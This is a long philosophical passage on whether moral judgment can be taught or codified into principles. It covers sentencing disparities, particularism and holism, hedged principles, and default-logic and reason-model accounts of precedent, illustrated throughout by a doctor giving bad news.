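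Decisions in real courts vary too. *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes* (Copus and Hübert, 2025) estimates that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, could come out differently depending only on which judges hear them.

A researcher at BI Norwegian Business School (2026) studied panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case. In up to half of the cases in which they disagreed, the judge who was usually more lenient wanted the harsher outcome. This suggests that judges differ over what matters in a particular case as well as over how severe to be in general, so adjusting for each judge's usual severity would probably not remove the disagreement. In the terms of the four tasks, the judges may be describing the offender differently before they choose a sentence.

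When fairness requires people to treat like cases alike, it isn't enough for each decision to be defensible by itself. An offender who goes to prison has a complaint if most judges would have let him go home, even if the law deliberately allows a range of sentences that includes his. A defender of judgment could say that every judge who stayed within the range judged acceptably, just as two doctors can break the same news well in different words. The comparison fails because the patient loses nothing if another doctor would have put it differently.

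The Polish results also suggest that giving reasons may not keep judgment honest. Every candidate wrote a long justification, and presumably most of these were intelligible to the others, but the candidates didn't read one another's. Uhl speaks of an "illusion of agreement" among judges, who can be the harshest in their district without knowing it because they assume that their colleagues judge as they do. Doctors are probably in a similar position, since few of them hear how their colleagues give bad news.

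These findings concern punishment, where judges have to turn a view about how serious a crime was into a number of months. People who agreed completely about the crime might still choose different numbers. The findings therefore don't show that moral judgment in general is random, but they make it hard to trust someone's judgment merely because she is well trained and has thought carefully.

### Whether anyone can teach judgment

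Kant called judgment a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. Hamm, a Canadian philosopher of education writing in 1974, thought that such views had turned judgment into a myth. He mainly criticized the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who held that judgment begins where rules end and that pupils learn it by watching a master at work.

Hamm's argument runs as follows:

1. People call moral judgments sound or unsound, so they must have a standard for assessing them.
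2. In morality, the standard consists of rules and principles.
3. A person who judges rationally uses the same standard to reach her judgment as others use to assess it.
4. Teachers can explain rules and principles, and how they apply to actual cases.

Therefore, teachers can teach moral judgment to the extent that they can teach these rules. Hamm compares Oakeshott's method to making children learn arithmetic by watching someone do sums without explaining them, which would take a lifetime. Oakeshott had agreed with the saying that casuistry is "the grave of moral judgment", but Hamm replies that casuistry is the essence of moral judgment.

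The third step is the doubtful one. Someone solving a crossword clue can check her answer against the clue and the letters already in the grid, but she doesn't usually find it by checking every word she knows. Similarly, the doctor might find the right sentence and see only afterwards why it was right. Hamm anticipates something like this and says that someone who suddenly realises the area of a rectangle while pruning roses must have considered length, width and multiplication in some order, however fast, or he wouldn't really *know* the answer. This is plausible for rectangles, where everyone agrees on the formula, but less convincing for the doctor, because nobody has a formula that would tell her which sentence to use.

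Hamm also concedes much to Kant. He says that pupils need practice and repetition, and that they haven't acquired a rule until they can apply it satisfactorily. Kant would say that a student who can recite a rule but misapplies it has the rule and lacks judgment, while Hamm would say that she doesn't yet have the rule. Both would give her more cases to practise on. Neither would be satisfied with the approach McDonough (1994) found common in North American schools, where teachers used examples to encourage children but assumed that knowing the rules was enough. McDonough mentions the campaigns that told teenagers to "just say no" to drugs. A girl who intends to say no may still take a pill when a friend offers her something for a headache, because she doesn't notice that this is the situation she was warned about.

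Hamm is most persuasive when he criticises teachers who could explain what they are doing but don't. If the doctor's colleague knew that he always asks patients what they suspect, he should have told her. She could have learned in a minute what took her four conversations to work out.

The four tasks also call for different kinds of teaching. A student can learn the principles of her profession from a book. To learn to notice, she needs someone to sit beside her and ask afterwards whether she saw, for example, the patient fold his insurance form. To learn to describe a situation, she can compare her account with a nurse's. She can learn to choose her words by trying them out on an actor and hearing how they sounded. Practice in one field may not help much in another. Dunn points out that we have no reason to think a doctor who is expert at recognising pneumonia will be better than other people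 at recognising a lie.

Practice improves judgment only if people find out when they were wrong. A doctor can learn from a phone call that her patient took "we have options" to mean that she could cure him, and she won't use that phrase again. But if she was wrong to give him the news on a Friday, when he had nobody to talk to until Monday, she may never find out, because he may never say so and a colleague who would have waited may never hear about it.

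## Whether moral knowledge can be written down as principles

A doctor who has learned never to say "we have options" when giving bad news can teach that rule in one sentence. Suppose that at the end of her career she writes down everything she has learned about giving bad news, and a student memorises all of it. Does the student know what the doctor knows?

To *codify* moral knowledge is to state it in a finite set of principles that a person could learn and apply. Whether this is possible is easy to confuse with two other questions. One is whether anyone can *formalise* moral reasoning, by representing it in a system with exact rules for what follows from what. The other is whether a machine can *compute* correct moral verdicts, by following an algorithm that gives one for every case.

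Whether people can write down what they know as principles is a separate question from whether exact rules determine what follows. The rules of chess are exact, so anyone can work out which positions could follow from a move, and computers beat every grandmaster. But no grandmaster can put what she knows about sacrificing pawns into a list of principles that would let a pupil play as well as she does. By contrast, a child can learn "Give up your seat to whoever needs it most" and use it on the bus, though nobody has exact rules for what follows from it when a pregnant woman and a man on crutches get on together.

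Furlan calls the claim that nobody can codify morality the *uncodifiability thesis*. As he states it, nobody can set out in full how moral properties depend on non-moral ones, or list within reason all the exceptions that moral principles need. The limit to what is finite or reasonable matters because most philosophers accept that two situations exactly alike in every non-moral respect must also be morally alike. In theory, then, a list could give the correct verdict on every possible act. But the list would be infinitely long, as Richard Holton points out in his half of the two-paper symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002). Even a finite list would be useless if it were too long to read in a lifetime.

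### McDowell on what a kind person knows

The best-known argument for the thesis comes from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which starts with kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. She also has to notice other things, because sometimes what matters is that one person has a right to something, even though another will be upset. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to recognise what situations require.

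If someone could state what a person with this ability knows, her decisions would follow from it by deduction:

1. Patients who ask about their results should hear the truth straight away.
2. This patient has asked about his results.
3. So he should hear the truth straight away.

McDowell thinks no set of principles could do this for all her decisions. However subtle the code, its author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to her. The first line above looks sensible until a patient stops the doctor in the car park to ask about his results, ten minutes before he drives his daughter to her wedding. The doctor can add an exception for weddings, but it won't cover a patient on his way to an exam. McDowell adds that she need not have changed her mind in either case, because her view was never one that a formula could capture.

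Aristotle's complaint about general laws is a stronger claim than O'Neill's, because it means that any code will sometimes prescribe the wrong act.

Many people resist the claim because they think consistency requires a rule, which McDowell calls a prejudice. If the doctor tells one patient at once and lets another wait until after the wedding, they suppose she must either be following a principle she could state with enough effort or be making it up as she goes along. McDowell argues against this with Wittgenstein's example of the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000. We tend to picture a person who understands "add 2" as having a mechanism inside her that produces the right numbers. Picturing this adds nothing to our confidence that she will write 1002 after 1000, because the finitely many numbers she has written so far fit countless mechanisms, including some that would go wrong tomorrow. McDowell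 thinks our confidence rests on what people share, including a sense of "what is similar to what else", a phrase he takes from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell.

If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity, moral judgment's dependence on one is no objection to it. Two doctors may argue about whether a long silence was cruel until one of them can only say, "Don't you see?" McDowell thinks she may be right even if there is no formula for cruelty that would settle the matter. He rejects the prejudice that, without such a formula, there is nothing to see and she is simply deciding what to call the silence. She can still try to persuade her colleague by describing the silence better or by talking about why cruelty matters.

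The argument removes a reason for thinking that moral knowledge *must* be codifiable, but doesn't show that it isn't. The rule "Add 2" also depends on shared responses, yet it has a perfectly good formula. McDowell acknowledges the difference in a note, where he says that mathematics has no hard cases and that this is a significant fact about it. So his thesis that moral knowledge can't be codified rests on his claim that exceptions will keep turning up. He supports this claim by citing Aristotle, who said that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and by saying that the alternative should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". The claim fairly describes the codes people have tried so far, but this support doesn't prove that it holds for all possible codes.

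The gap matters when philosophers use the uncodifiability thesis against rival theories. Furlan, who defends the thesis, argues that it creates serious difficulties for any theory with a single ultimate standard, such as utilitarianism. Theories with several principles that allow exceptions are less obviously threatened, though he thinks the thesis also challenges bioethicists who hope to specify their principles fully. But a utilitarian thinks that one sentence about happiness already states how rightness depends on non-moral facts. If she is right, the thesis is false, so critics can't use it to refute her without first showing that her sentence gives wrong verdicts. McDowell responds that he suspects people are drawn to utilitarianism partly because they can't bear to be without a decision procedure. That may be true of some utilitarians, but it is not evidence against their theory.

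### Whether kind acts have anything in common

Another argument for the thesis, which McDowell developed in a 1981 paper, is that moral concepts have no shape in non-moral terms. Kind acts can include telling someone the truth or keeping quiet, lending money or refusing to lend it, and sitting by someone's bed or leaving him alone. Someone who had no concept of kindness, and knew only how people moved and what they said, would find nothing that all these acts share and other acts lack. Garrett Cullity, in his half of the symposium, puts the claim more exactly by saying that no finite list of our descriptive concepts, joined by "or", covers all and only the things that a given evaluative concept covers.

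Cullity notices that this claim is about the concepts people happen to have, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could show that no such descriptive concept was possible. The claim also may not identify anything peculiar to morality. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why descriptions seem unable to capture what evaluative words pick out. "Furniture" may be a similar case, since a person who knew only the sizes, weights and materials of things would have trouble sorting wardrobes from packing crates. If Väyrynen is right, shapelessness reveals little about the nature of value. But the student with the memorised notes is no better off, because kindness is still hard to define, whatever the reason.

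### How anyone learns the word "right"

A student learns to recognise kindness from a limited number of cases. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) use facts like this to argue against particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles. They describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. When she learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, she judges it right. When she then learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Each time, she changes her mind because of information that can be stated in non-moral terms.

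Their argument from learning runs roughly like this:

1. People learn to use "right" from a finite number of cases.
2. They go on to apply it to new cases, and they mostly understand each other when they do.
3. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common in non-moral terms.

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2013) discusses an argument against particularism that starts from the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are. On this argument, if two acts are both right, something about them makes them so. If right acts followed no pattern, the word "right" would apply to them for no reason, so they must share one. Tsu replies that the argument isn't compelling, and that particularists can still hold that right acts have no natural feature in common.

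McDowell accepts that it is remarkable that a pupil who has seen a handful of examples, with some talk about each, can go on to new ones. But if she does it by grasping a formula, we have to explain how she worked it out from those examples when nobody has told it to her and she can't state it herself, which is at least as remarkable. He thinks it simpler to say that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, this sort of teaching changes which similarities people are sensitive to.

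The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares understanding a moral concept such as cruelty with understanding the word "and". In "it rained and it snowed", the word joins two statements. It does something different in "two and two make four", and something different again in "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child found downstairs at night. A competent speaker understands all of these uses without deriving them from a central meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that an act's being cruel can make, and can recognise new ones.

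People can learn a pattern without being able to state it. But the comparison with language also supports the view that moral knowledge can be written down. Speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, yet linguists have written down many of the rules of grammar. Perhaps moral philosophers are at the stage grammarians were at before they had worked out those rules. The argument from learning works well against anyone who thinks right acts have nothing in common, but it doesn't show that the pattern is short or simple enough for a student to learn from a page.

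The doctor's brain is finite, so it seems right that some finite description of how she reaches her verdicts must exist. But a description of every connection in her brain is not a set of principles that a student could learn and apply. It would also include her mistakes along with her insights.

Holton suggests that we shouldn't be alarmed if morality can't be codified, because arithmetic has a similar limitation. The logician Kurt Gödel's work implies that no finite set of principles lets us deduce every truth of basic arithmetic and no falsehoods. (We can still add any two numbers by following a routine, but arithmetic includes much more than addition.) Children learn arithmetic anyway, and people don't conclude from Gödel's work that its truths are arbitrary.

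### A joke at the wrong moment

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher and the most prominent particularist, argues from *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with a funny remark. Suppose a doctor has just told her patient that his cancer is back. He asks whether it is still worth buying a season ticket, and she thinks of a funny answer. If he is looking at her hopefully, wanting to be treated as the same man he was ten minutes ago, the fact that the answer is funny is a reason to give it. If he has just started to cry, the same fact is a reason not to give it, and a duller remark would do less harm. If he has taken out his hearing aid, whether the answer is funny makes no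 difference.

Dancy names the things that alter a reason in this way. The patient's readiness to laugh is an *enabler*. Without it, the funniness of the remark would not be a reason to joke, though the readiness is not itself a reason. A *defeater* stops a feature from being a reason, such as when the joke would offend him. An *intensifier* strengthens a reason, such as when the mood in the room has become gloomier than either of them wants.

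Holism goes further than Ross's theory, in which a duty still counts when a stronger one outweighs it. On Dancy's view, if the patient is crying, the doctor has no reason to make her joke, so she gives up nothing good by keeping it to herself.

Some philosophers reply that this description of the reason is incomplete. The usual example is enjoyment, which normally counts in favour of an activity but doesn't when the activity is tormenting someone. They say the real reason is that the enjoyment is harmless, and that harmless enjoyment counts in favour of every act that produces it. Cullity, who rejects this reply and thinks that some reasons vary while others don't, points out that sadism is only one of many exceptions. People also enjoy malice that falls short of sadism, the sight of an accident they did not cause, and pointless destruction. The only brief way to exclude all of these seems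 to be an evaluative word such as "innocuously" or "permissibly". The resulting reason always counts in favour of an act, but applying it requires judging which enjoyments are innocuous.

### Principles that list their own exceptions

Suppose that holism is true. It still doesn't follow that nobody can codify morality, and Holton explains why with a compost heap. Worms in a heap do best at a certain level of acidity. Adding something strongly alkaline is good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already too alkaline, so the same feature counts for adding it in one case and against it in the other. Yet the principle is simple. Leaving aside how much material there is, let *i* be the ideal acidity, *h* the heap's acidity now and *h′* what it would be afterwards. The material helps if

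|*h′* − *i*| < |*h* − *i*|,

that is, if it brings the heap closer to the ideal. Keeping compost is holistic, and a gardener can learn it from a leaflet.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, the best-known critics of the argument from holism, make the same point about ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they observe that the enablers and defeaters may themselves follow rules. For example, Kant arguably held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the Categorical Imperative. His theory is therefore holistic about happiness, even though it is based on principles. The doctor could likewise adopt the principle that a remark's being funny counts in favour of making it unless the hearer is distressed, would take offence, or can't hear.

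Dancy answers that even if such a principle were true, it would be a "cosmic accident", because nothing about the way reasons work requires them to fit a principle. McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that the principle has an exception for malice.

Defenders of principles argue that moral wisdom depends on them. A wise person can work out what to do in a full range of situations she has never met. They think she could do this only if a finite number of features can be reasons, and a finite number of conditions enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Critics answer that wise people can't do this in every situation. A doctor may be very good with patients and still not know what to do when something entirely new happens, such as a patient asking her to give the news to a hundred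 thousand people watching him online. If there are situations that even wise people can't work out, their wisdom can't prove that there are principles for everything.

McKeever and Ridge seem right that holism alone doesn't support uncodifiability. Holton agrees, and says that a particularist also needs the claim that relevant considerations never run out. McDowell made that claim, and holism adds no evidence for it. But nobody has produced a complete list of the relevant considerations. The doctor's principle about jokes already needs another exception, for a patient who isn't distressed now but will be when he remembers the joke that night. Even with a complete list, she would still have to judge whether a particular patient who is smiling is distressed.

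Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, raises a further difficulty for particularists. They hold that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine to produce a verdict. Berker argues that the second claim makes it hard to understand what they mean by a reason. If reasons added up like numbers, with honesty worth 3 and distress worth −2, we would know what it meant for honesty to count in favour of telling the truth. But if nobody can state how reasons combine, "counts in favour" is a metaphor that nobody can explain.

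Berker's objection is strong against any theory that builds everything else out of reasons, but it matters less to the doctor. She can say that she would have waited if the patient had not wanted to know. That explains how his wanting to know counted tonight, whether or not anyone can state how it would combine with other reasons in general.

### "And that's it"

Another way to deal with exceptions is to put a hedge into the principle instead of listing them. Holton has developed the most detailed version. He starts from the fact that in standard deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. If "this is a killing" and "nobody may kill" together entail that an act is wrong, then learning that it was done in self-defence can't cancel that conclusion, although it seems to.

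Holton's solution is to add a clause:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, *and that's it*, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle and facts *supersede* the ones in the argument. A principle and facts supersede others when they describe the act more specifically and lead to an incompatible verdict. When the killing is in self-defence, the third line is false, so the argument is still valid but no longer proves anything.

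Holton can therefore be a particularist and still believe in moral principles. He thinks that for every correct verdict there are true principles that entail it, but that no single finite set of principles entails every correct verdict, much as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother.

The third line, "that's it", still requires judgment. If there are infinitely many principles and facts that might bear on a case, nobody can check them all, so Holton accepts that nobody can be certain the line is true. He infers that principles are of limited use for finding out what to do but important for justifying it. The doctor can't tell from his argument whether she has overlooked something, but she can later set out her reasons, including "that's it", so that a colleague who disagrees can see which part to dispute.

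Other theories need a similar clause. Holton imagines a partygoer whose one rule is to talk to whoever has the most influence. He can't work out whom to approach from a list of guests and their influence unless he also knows that the list includes every guest. Utilitarians likewise need to know that they have counted every pleasure and pain.

Holton discusses a technical problem whose solution again requires judgment. Someone could pad a good argument by adding the premise that grass is green. The padded version is more specific, so by the definition it supersedes any argument for the opposite verdict. This makes "that's it" false in every argument from a bad principle such as "If something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it". The bad principle then has no counterexamples and is trivially true. Holton replies that a padded principle is not a real moral principle, because it contains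 more than it needs, though he admits that the details are not obvious. Applying this remedy requires knowing that the colour of grass is padding and that self-defence isn't, which is the original problem of telling which features matter.

Väyrynen has proposed hedges with more content. Roughly, a principle of his kind says that lying counts against an act provided that the lie has whatever feature makes lying objectionable when it is objectionable. That feature might be that the lie takes away someone's chance to decide for himself. A bluff at poker doesn't do that, so the principle doesn't count against bluffing. This hedge helps the doctor more than "other things being equal" because it gives her something specific to look for. But she still has to know what makes lying objectionable, which good people disagree about, and then judge whether putting the patient's insurance form in a drawer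 until Monday would take away his chance to decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further versions. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in normal conditions, and that conditions can be abnormal because the rule no longer serves its purpose, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. More recently, Ravi Thakral has argued that moral principles are *generics*, like "tigers have stripes". Generics differ in how many exceptions they can have. Nearly all mosquitoes have wings, but "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though most of them don't. A few generics, such as "bishops move diagonally" in chess, have no exceptions, and Thakral suggests that the principle against torturing babies for fun is like that. His account explains well how people can sincerely accept a principle while knowing that it has exceptions. But a doctor who knows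 that honesty is good for patients still doesn't know whether it is good for a particular patient, just as a man who knows that mosquitoes carry the virus doesn't know whether the one on his arm does.

### O'Neill and the particularists

Each of these hedges leaves something to judge, as O'Neill would expect. Like the particularists, she denies that principles are algorithms. If the uncodifiability thesis is true, it would also give her a better argument than Kant's regress that judgment has no complete rules, because the regress applies equally to addition.

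Philosophers disagree about whether a good person needs principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of particularism describes principles as "at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require", and adds that they may even lead her into error. O'Neill holds that principles are indispensable, even for learning from an example.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a principle. Particularists mainly attack principles that deliver a verdict, or that say a feature always counts the same way. O'Neill's principles only limit what a person may do. But holism can still be a problem for her. If a poker player's bluff is not wrong at all, then "do not deceive" doesn't always constrain people. She could answer that the players have agreed to bluffing, and that the principle forbids only deception that people have not accepted. McKeever and Ridge allow this kind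 of exception, and O'Neill can too, because she never claimed that a principle can be applied without judgment. But she can't accept that the doctor would do as well without any principles.

A doctor who wants to go home on a Friday evening may feel that her patient's results can wait. If she holds the principle that patients should hear their results the same day, she has to say what the exception is. A particularist doctor has to rely on her sense of the case, which her wish to go home is most likely to distort. McDowell warns that selfish fantasy makes it hard to see what a situation requires, and he recommends humility. A particularist can accept that wanting to go home is no reason to keep a patient waiting tonight without accepting that it is never a reason. But the doctor would be safer believing that it is never a reason, because tonight she is in a poor position to judge.

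## Logical models of reasons and precedents

A doctor thinks patients should hear their results the same day unless something unusual is going on. She decides to tell her patient this afternoon, then learns that he is about to drive his daughter to her wedding, so she may have to take back her conclusion. In standard deductive logic, new information never cancels a conclusion, which is why Holton added "that's it" to his arguments. Other logicians instead developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

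Raymond Reiter devised default logic, one of the best-known logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion, around 1980. A *default rule* allows a conclusion as long as nothing blocks it. For example, the rule that birds fly allows someone who hears that Tweety is a bird to conclude that Tweety flies, but they must withdraw this on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), John Horty turned this logic into a theory of reasons, in which a fact is a reason for a conclusion when a default rule leads from the fact to the conclusion.

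### Rules that defeat or cancel other rules

Take the patient who made his doctor promise to give him the survival figures straight away if his cancer returned, and who is now sitting in front of her with shaking hands. Two default rules apply:

- *Promise rule*: If you promised to give the figures today, give them today.
- *Harm rule*: If the figures would harm the patient today, don't give them today.

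She can't follow both rules. An *extension* is a set of conclusions that someone reaches by following as many of the rules as she consistently can, without adding anything that the facts and rules don't support. Here there are two extensions, one in which she gives the figures and one in which she doesn't. Horty considers two ways of understanding such a conflict. On the first, she ought to give the figures and she also ought not to, although she can't do both. On the second, she ought to do only what every extension includes, so the rules neither require her to give the figures nor forbid it.

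A priority between the rules removes the conflict. If the promise rule ranks higher, it defeats the harm rule, and only the extension in which she gives the figures remains. The harm is still a reason against giving them, just as Ross thought an outweighed duty still counts. Default rules can also set the priorities. For example, one might rank the promise rule higher if the patient has repeated his request this week.

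A ranking is cruder than a set of weights. In the basic version of the logic, two reasons that each rank below the promise lose to it even when they occur together, unless someone writes a further rule for the combination. Summing weights wouldn't always be right either. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but rain on a hot day may be pleasant. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) treats the way reasons combine as a separate problem.

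A rule can also cancel another rule instead of outranking it. Suppose the doctor has thought of a funny answer to her patient's question, and these three rules are correct:

1. If a remark is funny, make it.
2. If the hearer is crying, disregard rule 1.
3. If a remark is funny and the hearer is crying, don't make it.

When the patient is smiling, only rule 1 applies, so the fact that the remark is funny is a reason to make it. When he is crying, the rules are unchanged, but rule 2 cancels rule 1, and rule 3 makes the same fact a reason to keep quiet.

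Horty uses this kind of construction to argue against Dancy's argument from holism. He argues, as McKeever and Ridge also did, that reasons can vary from case to case and still follow from a short, fixed list of general principles. The logic also distinguishes exactly between a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one, like the harm of hearing the figures, and one that stops being a reason at all, like the funniness of a remark to someone in tears.

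Default logic can represent a reason as cancelled or as outweighed, but it doesn't show which has happened in a given case. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* discusses Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Normally, having borrowed a book from someone is a reason to return it to her. Dancy thinks this stops being a reason if she turns out to have stolen the book from a library. Someone else might say that the borrower still has some reason to return it to her, but a better reason to take it to the library. Default logic can represent the first description with a cancelling rule and the second with a ranking, and the borrower takes the book to the library either way. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which description is true.

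A particularist can also accept that the three rules about jokes work but doubt that any such list is complete. The logic determines what follows from the listed rules, but it can't show that the list is complete.

### Lemonade and trade secrets

Default logic also does not specify where the priorities come from. In common-law countries, where courts have to respect earlier decisions, judges supply the priorities. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that we should think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons rather than making rules and then amending them.

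Computer scientists began modelling arguments from precedent in the 1980s, when Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed the program HYPO. It compared trade-secret disputes along *dimensions*, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret, and used past cases to construct arguments for both sides. A later program, CATO, used *factors* instead. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a CATO factor as a stereotypical pattern of facts that favours one side, though other considerations can defeat it.

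One dispute often used as an example concerns a bar owner named Mason, who sued the Jack Daniel distillery over his recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) treats it as an undecided case and compares it with earlier ones. Two facts favour the distillery. Mason had told the recipe to one of its salesmen, and a customer with a good palate might have been able to work out the ingredients. But he had kept the recipe from most other people, which favours him.

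HYPO produced arguments but didn't determine when a past decision binds a later court. In *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), the legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. This explains why they may *distinguish* a precedent by pointing to something in the new case that the old one lacked. If the precedent had laid down a rule, a court that distinguished it would be changing the rule. On Lamond's view, the later court is weighing a reason that the earlier court never had to consider. Horty formalized the idea mathematically in 2011.

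### Two models of what a past case requires

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives clear versions of both of Horty's models. A case consists of a set of factors *X*, an outcome, and a *ground R*, the set of factors the court gave as its reason. Every factor in *R* must be in *X* and favour the winning side.

The **result model** ignores the ground. A past case requires the same outcome in a new case if two conditions hold:

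1. The new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the past case.
2. Every factor that favours the other side in the new case was also present in the past case.

So the new case has to be at least as strong for that outcome as the old one was.

The **reason model** uses the ground of a past decision, *R*, to rank sets of factors. A past case ranks a set *V* above a set *U* when *V* favours the winning side and includes all of *R*, and *U* consists of factors from *X* that favoured the losing side. Past cases are *inconsistent* if together they rank some *V* above some *U* and also rank that *U* above that *V*. If the past cases are consistent, a court may decide a new case on a given ground as long as adding its decision keeps them consistent. If no ground for one side passes this test, the court must decide for the other.

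Suppose a hospital ethics committee treats its own past decisions as binding, and a doctor asks it whether she may break a promise to give a patient survival figures. Four factors matter:

- *p*₁: The patient asked for the promise.
- *p*₂: The patient has to choose a treatment this week.
- *d*₁: The figures will distress the patient.
- *d*₂: The patient will be alone all weekend.

The first two favour keeping the promise and the others favour breaking it. The committee has decided one case before. That patient had asked for the promise (*p*₁), had to choose a treatment (*p*₂), and was going to be distressed (*d*₁). The committee told her doctor to keep the promise because she had asked for it, so the ground for the decision was *p*₁ alone.

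A new patient also asked for the promise and will be distressed, but he has no treatment to choose, so his case has only *p*₁ and *d*₁. On the result model, the committee is free to decide either way, because without *p*₂ the reasons for keeping the promise are weaker than they were for the first patient. On the reason model, the committee must tell the doctor to keep her promise. The first decision ranked {*p*₁} above {*d*₁}, and a decision to break the promise would reverse that ranking, because it could only rest on *d*₁.

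If the same man will also be alone all weekend, his case has *p*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Both models now leave the outcome open. The committee has never ranked his being alone against his having asked for the promise, so it may distinguish the first case by saying that his being alone is the stronger reason. It may also keep the promise. The reason model rules out only breaking the promise with his distress as the sole reason.

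| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁, *p*₂, *d*₁ | Keep the promise | Keep the promise |
| *p*₁, *d*₁ | Open | Keep the promise |
| *p*₁, *d*₁, *d*₂ | Open | Open, but a decision to break must rely on *d*₂ |

The models differ in the way that watching a colleague differs from hearing him explain what he did. Someone who knows only the facts and the outcome can't tell whether the choice of treatment mattered. If she also knows the stated ground, she can tell that it wasn't needed. So the reason model partly answers O'Neill's worry that examples don't show which of their features count, but only because someone has already picked out the feature that counted.

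The way the committee words its ground can have consequences its members don't expect. Suppose it breaks the promise to the man who will be alone, and gives *d*₂ as its only ground. A year later, another patient who asked for such a promise is going to be alone all weekend, but she is a retired actuary and the figures won't distress her. Her case has *p*₁ and *d*₂. Under the reason model, the committee must now break the promise to her, because it ranked {*d*₂} above {*p*₁} in its second decision. This is absurd, since being alone was a reason to wait only because the man was going to be upset. If the committee had given *d*₁ and *d*₂ together as its ground, the actuary's case would have remained open. The committee can use the model to work out what follows from either wording, but it has to judge for itself which wording expresses what it meant.

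### How much the past settles

The committee's four factors allow nine possible cases in which each side has at least one factor in its favour. The committee's first decision settles one of these cases on the result model and two on the reason model. If it then distinguishes that decision on the ground of *d*₂ alone, the totals rise to two on the result model and four on the reason model. Even on the reason model, five cases remain open, and the committee can decide each of them either way without contradicting its earlier decisions.

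Real disputes involve many more factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) uses 26 for trade-secret cases, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible descriptions of a case. A lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes it from the current case. The reason model makes this harder, but not hard enough. The paper recommends splitting each dispute into issues, such as whether the information was a secret at all. If no issue depends directly on more than five factors, 2⁵ = 32 precedents are enough to settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would settle every trade-secret case, even on the result model.

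This is a large reduction, but someone has to divide the dispute into issues, which can be the hardest part in ethics. The committee could treat "Will the figures harm him?" and "Did he want them?" as separate issues. A doctor might object that a patient's wishes affect what counts as harming him, so the committee should settle the two questions together.

Horty has also applied his account to words. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), decisions about what counts as a vehicle can rank the reasons for and against applying the word. They might establish that a child's tricycle isn't a vehicle, because its only relevant features are that it is slow and people ride it for fun. As decisions accumulate, fewer doubtful cases remain, provided the list of factors stays the same. But each new factor doubles the number of possible descriptions, and neither model can predict inventions, such as the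 electric scooter, that may require new factors.

A court still has to decide the cases that precedent leaves open. In *The logic of precedent*, Horty (2025) separates the "natural reasoning" by which people ordinarily reach decisions from the constraints that precedent adds. This division seems right, because the constraints keep a committee from contradicting itself but don't make its decisions good. A committee of Thomas Percival's colleagues could have recorded "the patient is of a nervous disposition" as a factor in favour of deception and then followed its precedents perfectly.

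Past decisions also contradict one another. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* extends the reason model to collections of cases that are already inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) considers when each case was decided and how senior the court was, which can settle some conflicts. Neither date nor seniority helps much outside the law. If one of the doctor's teachers kept such a promise and another later broke one, she shouldn't follow the second teacher just because his decision was more recent.

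### When a later court rereads the ground

The reason model assumes that everyone accepts the ground the first court gave. Mullins shows what happens if later courts can revise it. In his example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog. The court finds this was discrimination because the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash or in a cage. Later, another passenger wants to bring an unleashed assistance dog, and the court would rather not find in her favour. It says the first decision must have depended on the leash as well.

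The new ground fits the facts of the first case, so its outcome doesn't have to change. But if courts can do this to every precedent, they can expand each ground until it includes every factor that favoured the winner. The reason model then requires exactly what the result model requires. The ethics committee could avoid being bound by its first decision in the same way, by saying it had really told the doctor to keep her promise because the patient had asked for it *and* had a treatment to choose.

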